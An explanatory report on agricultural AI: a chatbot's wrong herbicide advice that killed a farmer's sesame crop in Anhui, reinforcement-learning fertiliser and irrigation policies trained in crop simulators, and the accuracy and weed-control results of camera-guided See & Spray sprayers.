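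Translation introduced some errors. Many English reports are based on a story from one Taiwanese outlet, CTWANT, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* relied on a machine translation of it. Fomesafen became "flusulfasulfaether", a substance that doesn't exist, which TechSpot then explained as flufenacet, a different herbicide. The OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents with an AI-written summary, has 150 acres in its title instead of 150 mu, which is six times the true area.

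*安徽滁州67岁农户吴大伯听AI洒农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎，AI农技建议还能信吗？* (街巷巡游记, 2026) is a long Chinese blog post labelled "generated by AI". In it, Wu phones the provincial farm advice line after the damage, but according to 百姓关注, the caller was a reporter. The error is harmless, but chatbots that combine public web pages may use pages like this one.

### Why the mixture killed the sesame

The Chinese reports give the correct names of all four products.

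| Product in the plan | What it is for | Name in the machine-translated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Haloxyfop-P-methyl | Kills grasses | "flupyrimethalin" |
| Fomesafen | Kills broadleaf weeds | "flusulfasulfaether" |
| Thiamethoxam | Kills sap-sucking insects such as aphids | "thiamethoxazine" |
| Emamectin benzoate | Kills caterpillars | "methyl salt" |

A herbicide is useful in a growing crop only if it harms the weeds much more than the crop. Haloxyfop does this in sesame because it blocks an enzyme that grasses need to make fats but barely affects the form of that enzyme found in broadleaf plants such as sesame. Fomesafen blocks a step in chlorophyll production, and the half-finished pigment builds up in the leaf, reacts with light and oxygen, and breaks open the cells. Soybean survives because it breaks fomesafen down quickly, but sesame lacks this protection, so its seedlings suffer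 the same damage as the weeds.

The timing also points to fomesafen, which scorches leaves within about a day, whereas haloxyfop takes one to two weeks to kill even the grasses it targets. Insecticides rarely kill a crop outright. The mixture may still have worsened the damage, because some formulations help others penetrate the leaf, and drones spray far less water than tractors do, so each droplet is more concentrated. No report gives the dose Wu used.

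The method of spraying mattered as well as the product. The dealer described fomesafen as a soybean herbicide that farmers can't use on sesame. But the technician said farmers can use it on some other crops if they direct the spray at the weeds and keep it off the crop. IT之家 merged the two statements and wrongly reported that even soybean needs directed spraying, when farmers routinely spray fomesafen over whole fields of soybean. The technician's condition makes sense for sesame, but a drone flying over the rows can't meet it. Wu's request for a drone plan ruled out the only method that might have spared his crop, and the reported plan didn't mention this.

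Haloxyfop and fomesafen are conventionally used together on soybeans, haloxyfop for grasses and fomesafen for other weeds. The chatbot most likely repeated a soybean treatment as advice for sesame, although only the company could confirm this. If so, the failure resembles covariate shift, because far more people write about weeds in soybeans than in sesame. Wu's question included the word "sesame", so the chatbot had the information it needed but gave it too little weight.

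The chatbot may also have had no good answer to give. 刘, 赵 and colleagues (2024), in *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议*, surveyed weeds in China's main sesame regions and found 86 species in 31 families. Farmers were using 15 herbicides against them. Broadleaf weeds were a widespread problem, partly because so few herbicides can be used on sesame. A competent adviser might have told Wu to spray only for grasses and to remove the broadleaf weeds by hoe or between the rows. That plan is incomplete and would disappoint a farmer with 10 hectares and a drone. A chatbot that always gives a complete plan will tend to fill the gap with advice meant for another crop.

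### Damage beyond the first season

Fomesafen can stay in the soil long enough to injure the next crop. In the northern province of Heilongjiang, the agriculture department (黑龙江省农业农村厅) advises in its *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点* waiting a year after a high dose before sowing maize, rice, rapeseed, potatoes, sunflowers, vegetables and several other crops, but it doesn't list wheat. Anhui is much warmer, which usually speeds up the breakdown, and Wu's dose may not have been high. Still, a farmer in his position should find out whether the residue could harm rapeseed before sowing it that autumn.

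The reports cover only the effect on the sesame. Thiamethoxam and emamectin benzoate are both highly toxic to bees, and emamectin benzoate is also highly toxic to many aquatic animals. Wu might have sprayed both even with good advice, so any harm to these animals could be blamed on the advice only if the sesame didn't need the insecticides.

### How a good record misled the farmer

Wu had reason to trust the app, since he had tried it for a year and its answers had seemed to work. But good answers on matters such as timing are weak evidence that the app can give sound advice on a herbicide for an unusual crop.

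Even if he had asked 300 questions and every answer had been right, the chatbot's error rate could plausibly have been as high as about 1%, by the standard rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. A 1% chance of losing 150,000 yuan is an expected loss of 1,500 yuan, while a call to the advice line is free. So calling before spraying everything would still have been worthwhile.

The 1% also applies only to more questions of the same kind. Imagine a chatbot that is always right on routine matters and wrong on 30% of questions about herbicides for minor crops, and a farmer for whom such questions are one in fifty. The overall error rate is then 0.6%, and the farmer has a 55% chance of getting through 100 questions without a single error. On the next herbicide question, the risk is still 30%. (The figures are invented, because nobody has published an error rate for Wu's app.)

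His record was probably also worse than it looked. If advice to fertilise a week early lowers the yield by 3%, the farmer is unlikely to notice, because there is no second field to compare. Wu could judge whether an answer was thorough and whether anything went visibly wrong afterwards, but he couldn't learn much from either about whether the advice was the best available. A plan that names four products looks just as thorough when one of them would kill the crop.

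### What earlier researchers and advisers had warned about

Specialists already knew of this weakness. In *Large language models and agricultural extension services* (*Nature Food*, 2023), Tzachor, Devare and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT models of the time on technical advice for cassava farmers in Nigeria. Because of the shortcomings they found, they proposed a design process that keeps human experts involved. OpenAI has replaced those models several times since, so the study is no guide to a chatbot's accuracy in 2026. The proposal is still relevant, because an expert would have spotted the Anhui failure immediately.

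عرب 48's *توصيات الذكاء الاصطناعي تتلف محاصيل أكثر من 100 دونم في الصين* (2026) relays two further warnings. A 2024 article in *Frontiers in Plant Science* noted that language models have limited ability to account for local conditions, and argued that no single general model suits every crop and task. Cornell University cautioned that AI systems may suggest pesticides that aren't registered for the crop, which is almost exactly what went wrong in Chuzhou. It advised growers to read the product label and ask a specialist.

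A developer can test for this fault without a field trial by asking the chatbot for a soybean weed plan, repeating the question with only the crop changed to sesame, cotton or sunflower, and checking every recommended product against the official register. If the recommendations stay the same when the crop changes, the chatbot is responding to the weeds and not the crop, much as a leaf classifier may respond to the background. The developer should report results for minor crops separately, because in an overall average, results for rice, wheat and maize would mask them.

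### Safeguards, judged against this case

The app already had one safeguard, a line of small type about possible errors. Wu said he had never noticed it, and that a single sentence of caution in the plan itself would have stopped him. He may be right, though people tend to say so afterwards. Even if he had noticed the line, it appeared above good and bad answers alike, so it could not have helped him judge which answers were wrong. To be useful, a warning has to appear more often when the answer is dangerous.

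According to 财富中文网's *字节的流量逻辑，为何在豆包这里失效了* (June 2026), Doubao began adding risk notices to answers about investment, medicine, law, psychology and medication, but left answers to everyday questions unchanged. Farm chemicals aren't among the subjects named. If Wu's app was Doubao, his question may have counted as everyday.

A general notice can still protect the company. 浙江法治报 (2026) describes how a Mr Liang asked a chatbot about a vocational college in June 2025 and received wrong information. When he objected, the chatbot's output repeated the error and included a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued, and the court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system can't make binding promises, and that a provider must give conspicuous notice of the system's limits and take the industry's usual measures to improve reliability. The company had done both. In a case like Wu's,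 it would be open to argument whether a small line that a regular user never saw is conspicuous enough, and the loss is also far more tangible.

A stronger safeguard ties the answer to official records. Kiến Thức's *Nghe theo AI, nông dân Trung Quốc mất trắng* describes Green Shield, an open-source crop protection model that Nanjing Agricultural University and several partners released in May 2026. Before answering, the system checks its recommendation against pesticide registrations, the crops each product may treat, the dose and a list of banned chemicals. This check would probably have stopped Wu's plan, because it looks up whether fomesafen is registered for sesame and doesn't depend on what the language model has learned about weeds. The article gives no error rate for the system.

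Such a check must recognise the product under every trade name and spelling. It must also account for the application method as well as the crop, since directed spraying and drone spraying carry different risks. It will reject most of what farmers use on a minor crop with few registered products.

A chatbot can also ask questions before it answers. Wu had already named his crop, but asking which weeds he had and how tall the sesame was might have shown whether he needed a broadleaf herbicide. Refusing every pesticide question is safer still, but it sends the farmer to another chatbot or to guesswork. A partial refusal would have served Wu better, giving him a plan for the grasses and telling him plainly that the broadleaf weeds needed a technician.

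Expert review was available. Anhui's farm advice line, 12316, answers pesticide questions for free, and 百姓关注 reports that township technicians will visit fields. The shop that sold the fomesafen could also have caught the mistake, since a dealer nearby knew at once that fomesafen was wrong for sesame. But review works only if someone asks for it, and after a year of good answers from the chatbot, Wu no longer had a reason to ask.

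The cheapest protection was a test strip. If Wu had sprayed one mu and waited a day, he would have lost at most about 1,000 yuan and saved the other 149 mu. A day is long enough for products that burn on contact, but a slow herbicide would have needed two weeks, and a strip can't reveal residues that harm next year's crop. Staged release applies the same idea to a whole AI system, by trying it on a small scale before wide use.

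### Compared with no advice at all

Many farmers have no technician within reach. Their alternative to a chatbot may be a neighbour, a half-remembered label or a dealer who earns money on each bottle. These sources also lead farmers to spray the wrong thing, but such mistakes seldom make international news. Nobody can tell from one widely reported loss how often chatbots fail, because nobody knows how many farmers asked similar questions and got sound answers.

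If routine advice from a chatbot earned a farmer an extra 50 yuan per mu each year, a figure invented for illustration, twenty years of gains would equal one lost crop at Wu's 1,000 yuan per mu. The farmer would then come out ahead on average if the chatbot destroyed a crop less than once in twenty years. Even so, a household without savings might not get through the year it lost its crop. To replace the 50 yuan with a real figure, researchers would need trials that compare farmers with and without a chatbot, and Lakshminarayan and colleagues found few such trials for any farm AI.

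The argument is weaker for Wu, who had a free advice line, and weaker for pesticides than for advice in general. Most of the benefit probably comes from frequent, low-stakes questions about timing, and most of the danger from a few questions about chemicals. A farmer with a phone and no adviser can still ask a chatbot about timing, and can read the label or spray one test strip before following its advice on chemicals.

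## Fertiliser and irrigation policies learned in crop simulators

A farmer makes dozens of decisions about fertilising and watering a crop over a season, and learns the result only at harvest. Researchers are training software to make these decisions in crop simulators, which compute day by day how a crop, its soil water and its nutrients respond to weather and management. The training produces a policy for how much nitrogen or water to apply in given conditions. A policy trained on the wrong seasons can over-fertilise a field without visibly harming the crop, so the mistake is much harder to notice than the dead sesame in Anhui.

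### How a policy learns from simulated seasons

For each day, a simulator uses temperature, sunlight and rain to calculate how far the crop has developed, how much light its leaves catch and how much growth that light allows. It then updates the water in the soil, adding rain and irrigation and subtracting evaporation, drainage and uptake by roots. It tracks nitrogen in a similar way. If the crop needs more water or nitrogen than its roots can take up, growth slows. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) describes a simulator that tracks 203 values for crop and soil and seven for the weather. A farm can measure only a few of these, so a policy usually relies on a short list, such as growth stage, soil moisture and rainfall.

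The policy learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. At each decision in the simulated season, it receives an observation, takes an action such as applying 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare, and gets a reward, a number that is higher for better results. This repeats until harvest, and then a new season begins.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability*, used a common form of this called Q-learning. For each observation o and action a, a neural network estimates Q(o, a), the total reward from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. The training program then corrects the estimates with the results of simulated days:

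Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

Here r is that day's reward, o′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available at that point. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in this study, makes later rewards count slightly less, and α controls the size of the correction. The trained policy picks the action with the highest Q.

Learning this way takes many bad seasons. Wang and colleagues ran 6,000 simulated seasons for each policy. Solow and colleagues timed the same simulator at about 0.4 seconds per maize season, so the simulation alone would take around 40 minutes. In a field, the same training would take 6,000 years and ruin many crops.

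### Nitrogen for maize in Iowa

Wang and colleagues trained their policies in DSSAT, a simulator that researchers have used for more than 30 years, on Iowa maize without irrigation. The policy could apply nitrogen in steps of 10 kg per hectare, up to 200 kg a day. Its reward over a season was

R = w₁Y − w₂N − w₃L

where Y is the yield, N the nitrogen applied and L the nitrate leaching, all in kilograms per hectare. For 1999, w₁ was $0.07087, the price of a kilogram of maize, and w₂ was $0.39, the price of a kilogram of nitrogen. Leaching has no market price, so they followed an earlier study and made w₃ five times w₂, or $1.95.

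The policy's nitrogen use depended heavily on the information it received. A version that received ten variables for the current day applied 560 kg per hectare in 1999. Another received the same ten variables for the last five days and reached almost the same yield with 180 kg. An expert schedule supplied with the simulator needed 224 kg.

These policies were trained and tested on the same 1999 weather. To test other conditions, Wang and colleagues kept the 180 kg policy fixed, made the weather warmer or drier, and trained a new policy for each change. The table gives the reward in dollars per hectare, calculated from their yields, doses and leaching at 1999 prices. The expert schedule always applies 224 kg.

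| Change to 1999 weather | Fixed policy | Retrained policy | Expert schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 585 | 585 | 567 |
| 0.5°C warmer | 623 | 655 | 642 |
| 2°C warmer | 608 | 616 | 574 |
| 5°C warmer | 250 | 322 | 260 |
| 20% less rain | 543 | 570 | 558 |
| 50% less rain | 438 | 470 | 452 |
| 80% less rain | 100 | 270 | 198 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a fixed policy works under small changes in climate but needs retraining for extremes. The warming results mostly support this. With 2°C of warming, the fixed policy came within about 1% of the retrained one. With 5°C, when the heat nearly halved the yield, the fixed policy applied 250 kg of nitrogen and the retrained policy only 60 kg.

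The conclusion is weaker with less rain. When rainfall dropped by a fifth, which is not an extreme change, the expert schedule already earned slightly more than the fixed policy, and it stayed ahead at every larger reduction. The schedule doesn't respond to the weather, so a learned policy that earns less has gained nothing from its observations. Developers can easily run this comparison for every condition they test.

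In two real seasons, policies trained on the previous year's weather applied more nitrogen and harvested less maize than policies trained on the season itself. In the 1983 heatwave, the policy trained on 1982 applied 320 kg of nitrogen per hectare and harvested 7,318 kg of maize, while the one trained on 1983 applied 110 kg and harvested 8,098 kg. In the 1988 drought, the policy trained on 1987 applied 200 kg and harvested 3,820 kg, while the one trained on 1988 applied 130 kg and harvested 4,344 kg. Maize grain is roughly 1.3% nitrogen, so the 7,318 kg harvest would have removed only about 95 kg of the 320 kg applied. Much of the rest could have ended up in groundwater and streams, but the study gives no leaching figures for these years.

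The retrained policies were trained on the same weather they were tested on, but nobody could have retrained a policy in April 1988 on that summer's drought. The comparison therefore measures what the old policy lost, but not how much of that loss retraining could have prevented in time. Each of these policies learned from a single year, so narrow training may explain much of the failure. A more practical remedy than retraining is to train on many past years, including hot and dry ones, and keep other years for testing.

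The simulator may also have exaggerated the drought's effect. Simulated yield fell by 61.5% from 1987 to 1988 under the old policy and by 56% under the retrained one, but Iowa's actual yields fell by 38.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to leaving out irrigation, which is doubtful because they also note that Iowa maize typically grows without it.

### How much weight leaching needs

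Including leaching in the reward doesn't guarantee that leaching affects the result. DSSAT's learning environment provides two expert schedules, and Wang and colleagues ran both in the 1999 season.

| Schedule | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Nitrate leached (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low nitrogen | 6,236 | 56 | 0.12 |
| High nitrogen | 9,247 | 224 | 0.26 |

Before any charge for leaching, the low schedule earns 0.07087 × 6,236 − 0.39 × 56, or about $420 per hectare. The high schedule earns about $568, which is $147.90 more, and leaches 0.14 kg more nitrate. The ranking reverses only if 0.14 × w₃ exceeds $147.90, which requires a leaching weight w₃ above roughly $1,056 per kilogram, about 540 times the study's weight of $1.95. At the study's weight, leaching reduces the high schedule's reward by only 51 cents.

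A small weight on leaching can still improve the timing of fertiliser applications. Wang and colleagues trained policies with weights of up to $19.50 per kilogram, 50 times the price of nitrogen. At higher weights, the policies applied the same total amount of nitrogen but less of it on rainy days, and leaching fell. The policy from the main experiment caused no more leaching than the low schedule and yielded 48% more, so the low schedule would not be the better choice at any weight on leaching.

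The threshold of $1,056 also depends on the simulated leaching, which is extremely low. Drained maize fields in Iowa commonly lose tens of kilograms of nitrogen per hectare each year. If leaching under the two schedules differed by 14 kg instead of 0.14 kg, the threshold would be about $10.60, or five times the weight in the study. The simulator's low leaching may therefore be a bigger problem than the weight.

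One reason may be that the simulated season ended on 30 October, before winter and spring rain could wash out the nitrate left after harvest. Wang and colleagues also doubt the figures from their driest runs, where the simulator returned its smallest positive value, 0.001 kg per hectare. Real soils can lose more through cracks and occasional heavy rain.

### Unfamiliar weather and unfamiliar crops

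In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained policies on many seasons and tested them on others. Their framework connects DSSAT with two more simulators: WOFOST, which the EU's yield forecasting system uses, and Cycles, which follows crops and soil over many years. Their policy is a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that receives the goal, the state of the crop and soil, and the available actions as text, then produces brief reasoning and an action. For each training scenario, the program simulates the season four times and makes the model more likely to repeat choices from the better-scoring attempts.

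The score is the harvest minus the cost of fertiliser and water, converted into tonnes of crop per hectare. Gui and colleagues also trained a small conventional neural network on the same planned number of simulated seasons, and scored a policy that applies no fertiliser or water. If another policy scores lower than that one, its fertiliser and water cost more than they added to the harvest.

For the weather test, they trained on ordinary seasons of chickpea and potato in WOFOST, then tested each crop on 128 seasons of every type in the table. The network with one pass used each batch of training data for a single round of updates, as the language model did, while the other network reused each batch eight times.

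| Test seasons | Language model with reasoning | Network, one pass | Network, eight passes | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickpea, normal | 2.06 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.01 |
| Chickpea, dry | 1.85 | 0.54 | 2.85 | 0.01 |
| Chickpea, wet | 1.57 | 0.17 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Chickpea, hot | 1.49 | 0.32 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| Chickpea, cold | 0.74 | −0.80 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Potato, normal | 8.55 | 5.99 | 9.35 | 0.10 |
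| Potato, dry | 6.83 | 3.29 | 7.79 | 0.09 |
| Potato, wet | 9.62 | 7.42 | 10.32 | 0.11 |
| Potato, hot | 10.77 | 7.69 | 10.51 | 0.14 |
| Potato, cold | 7.86 | 5.28 | 8.37 | 0.10 |

The language model beat the one-pass network in all ten tests, but the eight-pass network beat the language model in nine of them. Gui and colleagues trained the eight-pass network only once for this comparison, so its exact scores are uncertain. Even so, the results do not show that language models handle unusual weather better than small networks.

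The scores also don't measure how much a policy lost by training on ordinary weather. Potatoes earned less in dry seasons than in normal ones, but they might have done so under any policy. To separate the effect of training from the effect of dry weather, the test would need a policy trained on dry seasons, like the retrained ones in Iowa, and it has none. The unusual seasons are also fairly mild. The cold group, for example, comes from the coldest fifth of a pool of places and years, so it may include normal years in cold places.

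In the crop test, the policies trained on four, eight or 16 crops and then managed four new ones: barley, groundnut, pigeonpea and onions grown for seed. A list of 23 traits described each crop. On the new crops, the language model averaged 1.63 to 1.83 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.42 for doing nothing. The one-pass network averaged 0.25 to 0.41, which was worse than doing nothing.

That network also did worse than doing nothing on the crops it had trained on, scoring 0.13 to 0.46 tonnes against 0.72. It had therefore not learned the task well, so its score on new crops is weak evidence about transfer. With eight passes, it averaged 1.64 to 2.01 tonnes on the new crops, about as good as the language model.

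The language model's average doesn't show how often it did worse than no treatment, which was in 33% of simulated seasons on the new crops and 17% on familiar crops. Its average for groundnut was close to zero. In the seasons when it did worse, a farmer would have earned more by leaving the crop alone, and the wasted fertiliser could still have polluted water. Developers should therefore report the share of seasons in which a policy does worse than no treatment, along with the average.

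Doing nothing is also easy to beat in some of these tests. Potatoes grown without inputs yielded only about 0.1 tonnes per hectare, which is very little for ordinary farmland and probably means the simulated soil starts with few nutrients. Gui and colleagues also wrote rules based on published farm recommendations, but these did worse than doing nothing in eight of the ten weather tests. Neither comparison shows how the policies would do against a competent farmer.

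Without the written reasoning, the same language model mostly learned to do nothing in both tests. A first dose of fertiliser costs money and may not pay for itself unless other doses follow. Once the model does nothing in all four attempts at a season, their scores are identical and it has nothing to learn from. For potatoes, training stopped after 14 to 27 of the planned 200 steps. Reasoning may help by keeping the attempts varied, although a single pair of runs with another language model, Llama, didn't show this benefit.

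However, the reasoning isn't a dependable explanation for a farmer. In one published example, the reasoning treated 27 kg of tubers per hectare as high, although a successful harvest is thousands of kilograms per hectare. It then recommended potassium, which the soil did lack.

Missing soil data caused a much clearer failure. In a test on maize, Gui and colleagues removed soil nutrient and moisture values from the model's input. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and the scripted rules score 1, the model's average score fell from 5.4 to 0.9, below the 1.4 it scored before training. Removing the weather data made almost no difference. A farm with no soil sensors, or a broken one, could face the same problem. Developers can test for it by removing each group of inputs in turn.

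### What the reward leaves out

The default score in *AgriManager* has no term for leaching or the condition of the soil. In kilograms of crop per hectare, it is

profit = Y − 3.5N − 5.5P − 2.25K − 0.05W

where N, P and K are kilograms of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, and W is millimetres of irrigation. The best policy under this score keeps adding nitrogen until the last kilogram brings in only 3.5 kg of crop. Suppose that a fifth of that last kilogram leaches, and that the score subtracts 17.5 kg of crop per kilogram leached, which is five times the nitrogen price, as in Iowa. The best policy would then stop once the last kilogram brought in 7 kg of crop. Leaving out leaching therefore favours higher doses, though how much higher depends on how the crop responds.

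Water is almost free under this formula. Irrigating with 70 mm, or 700 cubic metres per hectare, costs the same as one kilogram of nitrogen. The formula therefore creates little incentive to save groundwater. Waterlogging and salt affect the policy's score only if the simulator turns them into a lower yield before the season ends.

A longer test in the Cycles simulator had the same omission. The language model chose between maize and soybean every year for 19 years. Its observations included soil nitrate and several kinds of nitrogen loss, but the reward was gross revenue (yield times price), so soil damage counted only if it lowered a harvest within those 19 years.

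Gui and colleagues also defined other goals, including nutrient stewardship, which penalises excess fertiliser and soil nutrients outside a target range at the end of the season. When the prompt described this goal, a policy trained on yield alone scored better on it than the untrained model. This suggests that a user could add some environmental goals without retraining. But the goal also includes yield, so the combined score doesn't show how much nitrogen stayed in the soil.

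Even a heavy penalty during training may not prevent fertiliser runoff. Solow and colleagues trained a potato policy with a penalty of 10,000 points whenever rain or irrigation fell on fertiliser on the soil surface and caused runoff. The policy still caused runoff on some days, even when its inputs included both the rain and the fertiliser. A fixed limit outside the policy, such as a cap on the seasonal dose or a block on spreading before forecast rain, would probably be more reliable.

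A penalty also requires a way to compute the harm. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Agricultural Management Considering N2O Emission and Climate Variability with Uncertainties*, wanted to penalise nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that fertilised soil releases, but the DSSAT learning environment doesn't predict it. They trained a separate model on 919 samples, and it explained about 65% of the variation in its test data. Its four inputs were rain over the previous two days, rain over the previous seven days, air temperature, and days since the last nitrogen top-dressing. Because the model doesn't include the fertiliser dose, a penalty based on its predictions can encourage better timing but can't distinguish a large application from a small one.

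Slow damage would count for little even if a simulator computed it perfectly. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, as in the Iowa study, a penalty that comes a year later keeps only 2.6% of its weight. Nitrate that takes ten years to reach a well would have almost no effect on what the policy learned. Developers could avoid this by penalising the policy at harvest for the nitrate still in the soil.

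### From one simulator to another

A policy that has learned how maize responds to nitrogen and water should still do reasonably well in a different maize simulator. Gui and colleagues trained the language model in each of their three simulators and tested it in all three. The table gives profit in tonnes of grain per hectare, which can be compared only within a column.

| Policy | Tested in WOFOST | Tested in DSSAT | Tested in Cycles |
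|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in WOFOST | 6.41 | 3.91 | 10.11 |
| Trained in DSSAT | 4.60 | 6.97 | 9.87 |
| Trained in Cycles | 4.21 | 3.05 | 11.35 |
| Language model before training | 5.03 | 1.07 | 10.71 |
| Scripted rules | 2.22 | 7.36 | 10.83 |
| Doing nothing | 0.12 | 1.07 | 4.27 |

In four of the six transfers between simulators, the trained model managed maize worse in the new simulator than the untrained model did. It did better in the two transfers into DSSAT, but only because the untrained model never produced a valid answer there, which counted as doing nothing. In DSSAT and Cycles, the scripted rules, which are simple timed schedules, beat every policy trained in another simulator.

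Different crop equations are only one possible cause, because the simulators also allow different actions. WOFOST offers four fixed doses of nitrogen or water, DSSAT accepts freely chosen amounts, and Cycles has no irrigation. The sites, weather and observed variables also changed. In one run that moved from Cycles to DSSAT, 91% of the model's answers were invalid. The DSSAT test covers a single site with one soil, and the Cycles test has 13 different weather years, which is few for judging performance in rare seasons.

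Training in several simulators may help. Gui and colleagues trained one policy on eight combinations of simulator, available actions and goal, then tested it on combinations they had left out. On the profit task in DSSAT, it achieved about 86% of the gain of a policy trained on that task. On the profit tasks in WOFOST and Cycles, it did slightly worse on average than the untrained model.

### From the simulator to the field

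The poor transfer between simulators suggests that policies may also do poorly in real fields, but it doesn't measure how poorly. Transfer to a farm could be easier than transfer between simulators, because a developer can keep the units and available actions the same as in training. It could also be harder, because the simulators have no faulty sensors or equipment delays and usually leave out weeds, pests and compacted soil. A useful test before any field trial would be to train a policy in two simulators and require it to beat a fixed schedule in a third, with the same actions and units.

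Calibrating a simulator with local measurements should also narrow the gap. *NDRL* (Xu and He, 2025) calibrated DSSAT with cotton experiments from 2023 and 2024 on a farm in Xinjiang, in north-western China. The simulated yields then had errors of 5.0% and 2.7% in the two years. The learned policy for water and nitrogen raised simulated yield by 4.7% over the best alternative in both years. That gain is about as large as the simulator's error, so only a field comparison could establish whether it is real. The reward combines yield with terms for water and nitrogen stress, and also omits leaching.

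Solow and colleagues wrote in 2025 that real-world use of reinforcement learning in farming was limited to crop monitoring and controlled settings such as greenhouses. Gui and colleagues describe farm trials as the next step, and warn against using their policies to schedule inputs without local agronomic review and field validation. The Iowa, *AgriManager* and Xinjiang results for learned policies all come from simulations. The excess nitrogen in the 1983 and 1988 tests is therefore evidence of how a policy can fail, but nobody has traced polluted water to one of these policies.

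A field trial could apply the policy's doses on some strips and the farm's usual schedule on others, with an agronomist free to veto any dose. Besides yield, the researchers should measure nitrate in the soil after harvest and in drainage water through the winter. A soil sample in autumn could reveal surplus nitrate long before it reached a deep well.

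## Sprayers that recognise weeds

Commercial farms already use camera sprayers, whereas the fertiliser policies have mostly stayed in simulators. Farmers used John Deere's See & Spray system on 5 million acres (about 2 million hectares) in 2025, according to High Plains Journal's *John Deere customers use See & Spray technology across 5 million acres*. In Farm Equipment's *Deere reports growth in See and Spray and planter technology adoption*, a company executive claims herbicide savings of more than 50%. But a sprayer also saves herbicide when it misses a weed, so savings alone don't show how well the cameras work.

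### From image to nozzle

Iowa State University Extension's *Precision Spraying Technology* (2024) shows forward-facing cameras along the whole boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles. In See & Spray, a model computes the probability that each pixel belongs to a weed, to the crop or to neither. If the weed probability exceeds a threshold, the software treats that spot as weed, determines which nozzles can reach it and opens them as the boom passes.

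Older spot sprayers have an easier task, because they work on bare soil and treat every green plant as a weed. *Herbicide Efficacy of Spot Spraying Systems in Fallow and Postharvest* describes two such products, WEED-IT and WeedSeeker, which use light sensors to distinguish plants from soil and switch individual nozzles on and off. *Targeted herbicide spraying systems* calls this "green-on-brown" and calls finding weeds within a growing crop "green-on-green". A green-on-brown sensor can still detect a weed species that is new to the district, because the plant is green, but a green-on-green model may mistake it for crop or miss it.

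### What the threshold trades

See & Spray has five sensitivity settings, from lowest to highest. In 2022, the lowest setting used a threshold of 0.9, the medium 0.7 and the highest 0.4. At a threshold of zero, the machine sprays the whole field. The operator's screen shows only the names of the settings.

Each threshold implies a judgement about how bad a missed weed is compared with a needless spray. Let p be the probability that a spot is a weed, M the loss from missing a weed and S the loss from a needless spray. Spraying is worthwhile if pM > (1 − p)S, or p > S / (S + M). If the probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 0.4 is right when M is 1.5 times S, and a threshold of 0.9 is right only when S is nine times M. The latter is hard to believe for any weed that sets thousands of seeds.

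In *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) measured how often the sprayer hits its targets. In 2022 they ran 11 trials in maize, cotton and soybean across five US states. They marked individual weeds with stakes, mixed blue dye into the herbicide and checked each marked weed for dye after the sprayer had passed. Their analysis covers 7,164 weeds. *Optimizing John Deere See & Spray™*, a University of Arkansas advice sheet for farmers, also by Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, adds figures for larger plants. The table gives the share hit among pigweeds, which include Palmer amaranth and waterhemp, two of the most troublesome weeds in American soybean.

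| Sensitivity | Pigweed 2.5 cm tall | Pigweed 7.6 cm tall |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 91.1% | 95% |
| Medium | 73.3% | 82% |
| Lowest | 53.2% | 70% |

The sprayer missed about five times as many small pigweeds at the lowest setting as at the highest. The model probably recognised fewer weeds than these figures suggest, because the wide spray fans also wet undetected weeds next to detected ones. A machine with narrower fans would save more herbicide but miss some of these undetected weeds.

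Avent and colleagues say the lowest setting isn't meant for typical applications, and suggest it for large targets such as crop plants that sprout from last year's spilled grain. Farmers may choose it anyway. In Pennsylvania, John Wallace's team collected data from 75 fields and used the lowest setting in its trials. Wallace told the Soybean Research & Information Network, in *Targeted spray technology tradeoffs and patterns*, that the producer was accepting some risk of escaped weeds to save more herbicide.

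### Three seasons on the same plots

Most trials last one season, which is too short to show what happens to the seeds of weeds that escape. *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with See and Spray™* is more useful because Jason Norsworthy and other weed scientists in Arkansas treated the same soybean plots in the same way from 2022 to 2024. They compared ordinary spraying of the whole plot with See & Spray at its highest and lowest settings, using six plots for each. They sprayed every plot in full with herbicide at planting, so the methods differed only in the two later sprays each year.

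| Result | Whole plot sprayed | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area sprayed, first of the two later sprays | 100% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Palmer amaranth able to set seed at harvest, per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Rise in Palmer amaranth germinating from the soil over three years, per m² | 783 | 1,077 | 2,246 |
| Yearly cost of the later sprays, per hectare | $227 | $141 | $119 |
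| Soybean yield, kg per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |

The highest setting would have saved the farmer about four fifths as much money as the lowest, while controlling weeds nearly as well as spraying the whole field. At the lowest setting, weeds at spraying time rose from 867 per hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third, an increase of about 262% a year. The university's press release, *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025), instead reports an increase of 280% a year in the weed seeds in the soil.

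The lowest setting controlled weeds worst, but it also had the lowest cost and the highest yield, perhaps because less herbicide landed on the soybeans. A farmer who judged the sprayer by three years of accounts would have chosen that setting.

The trial covers one site with small plots, and seeds may have spread from weedy plots to their neighbours, which would make the settings look more alike than they are. Deere changed the detection software during the three years, and the researchers used each year's commercial version. Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology helped pay for this trial and the 11 trials of 2022, and three of its employees co-wrote the 2022 study, so these university trials are not fully independent. The unflattering results at the lowest setting offer some reassurance about bias.

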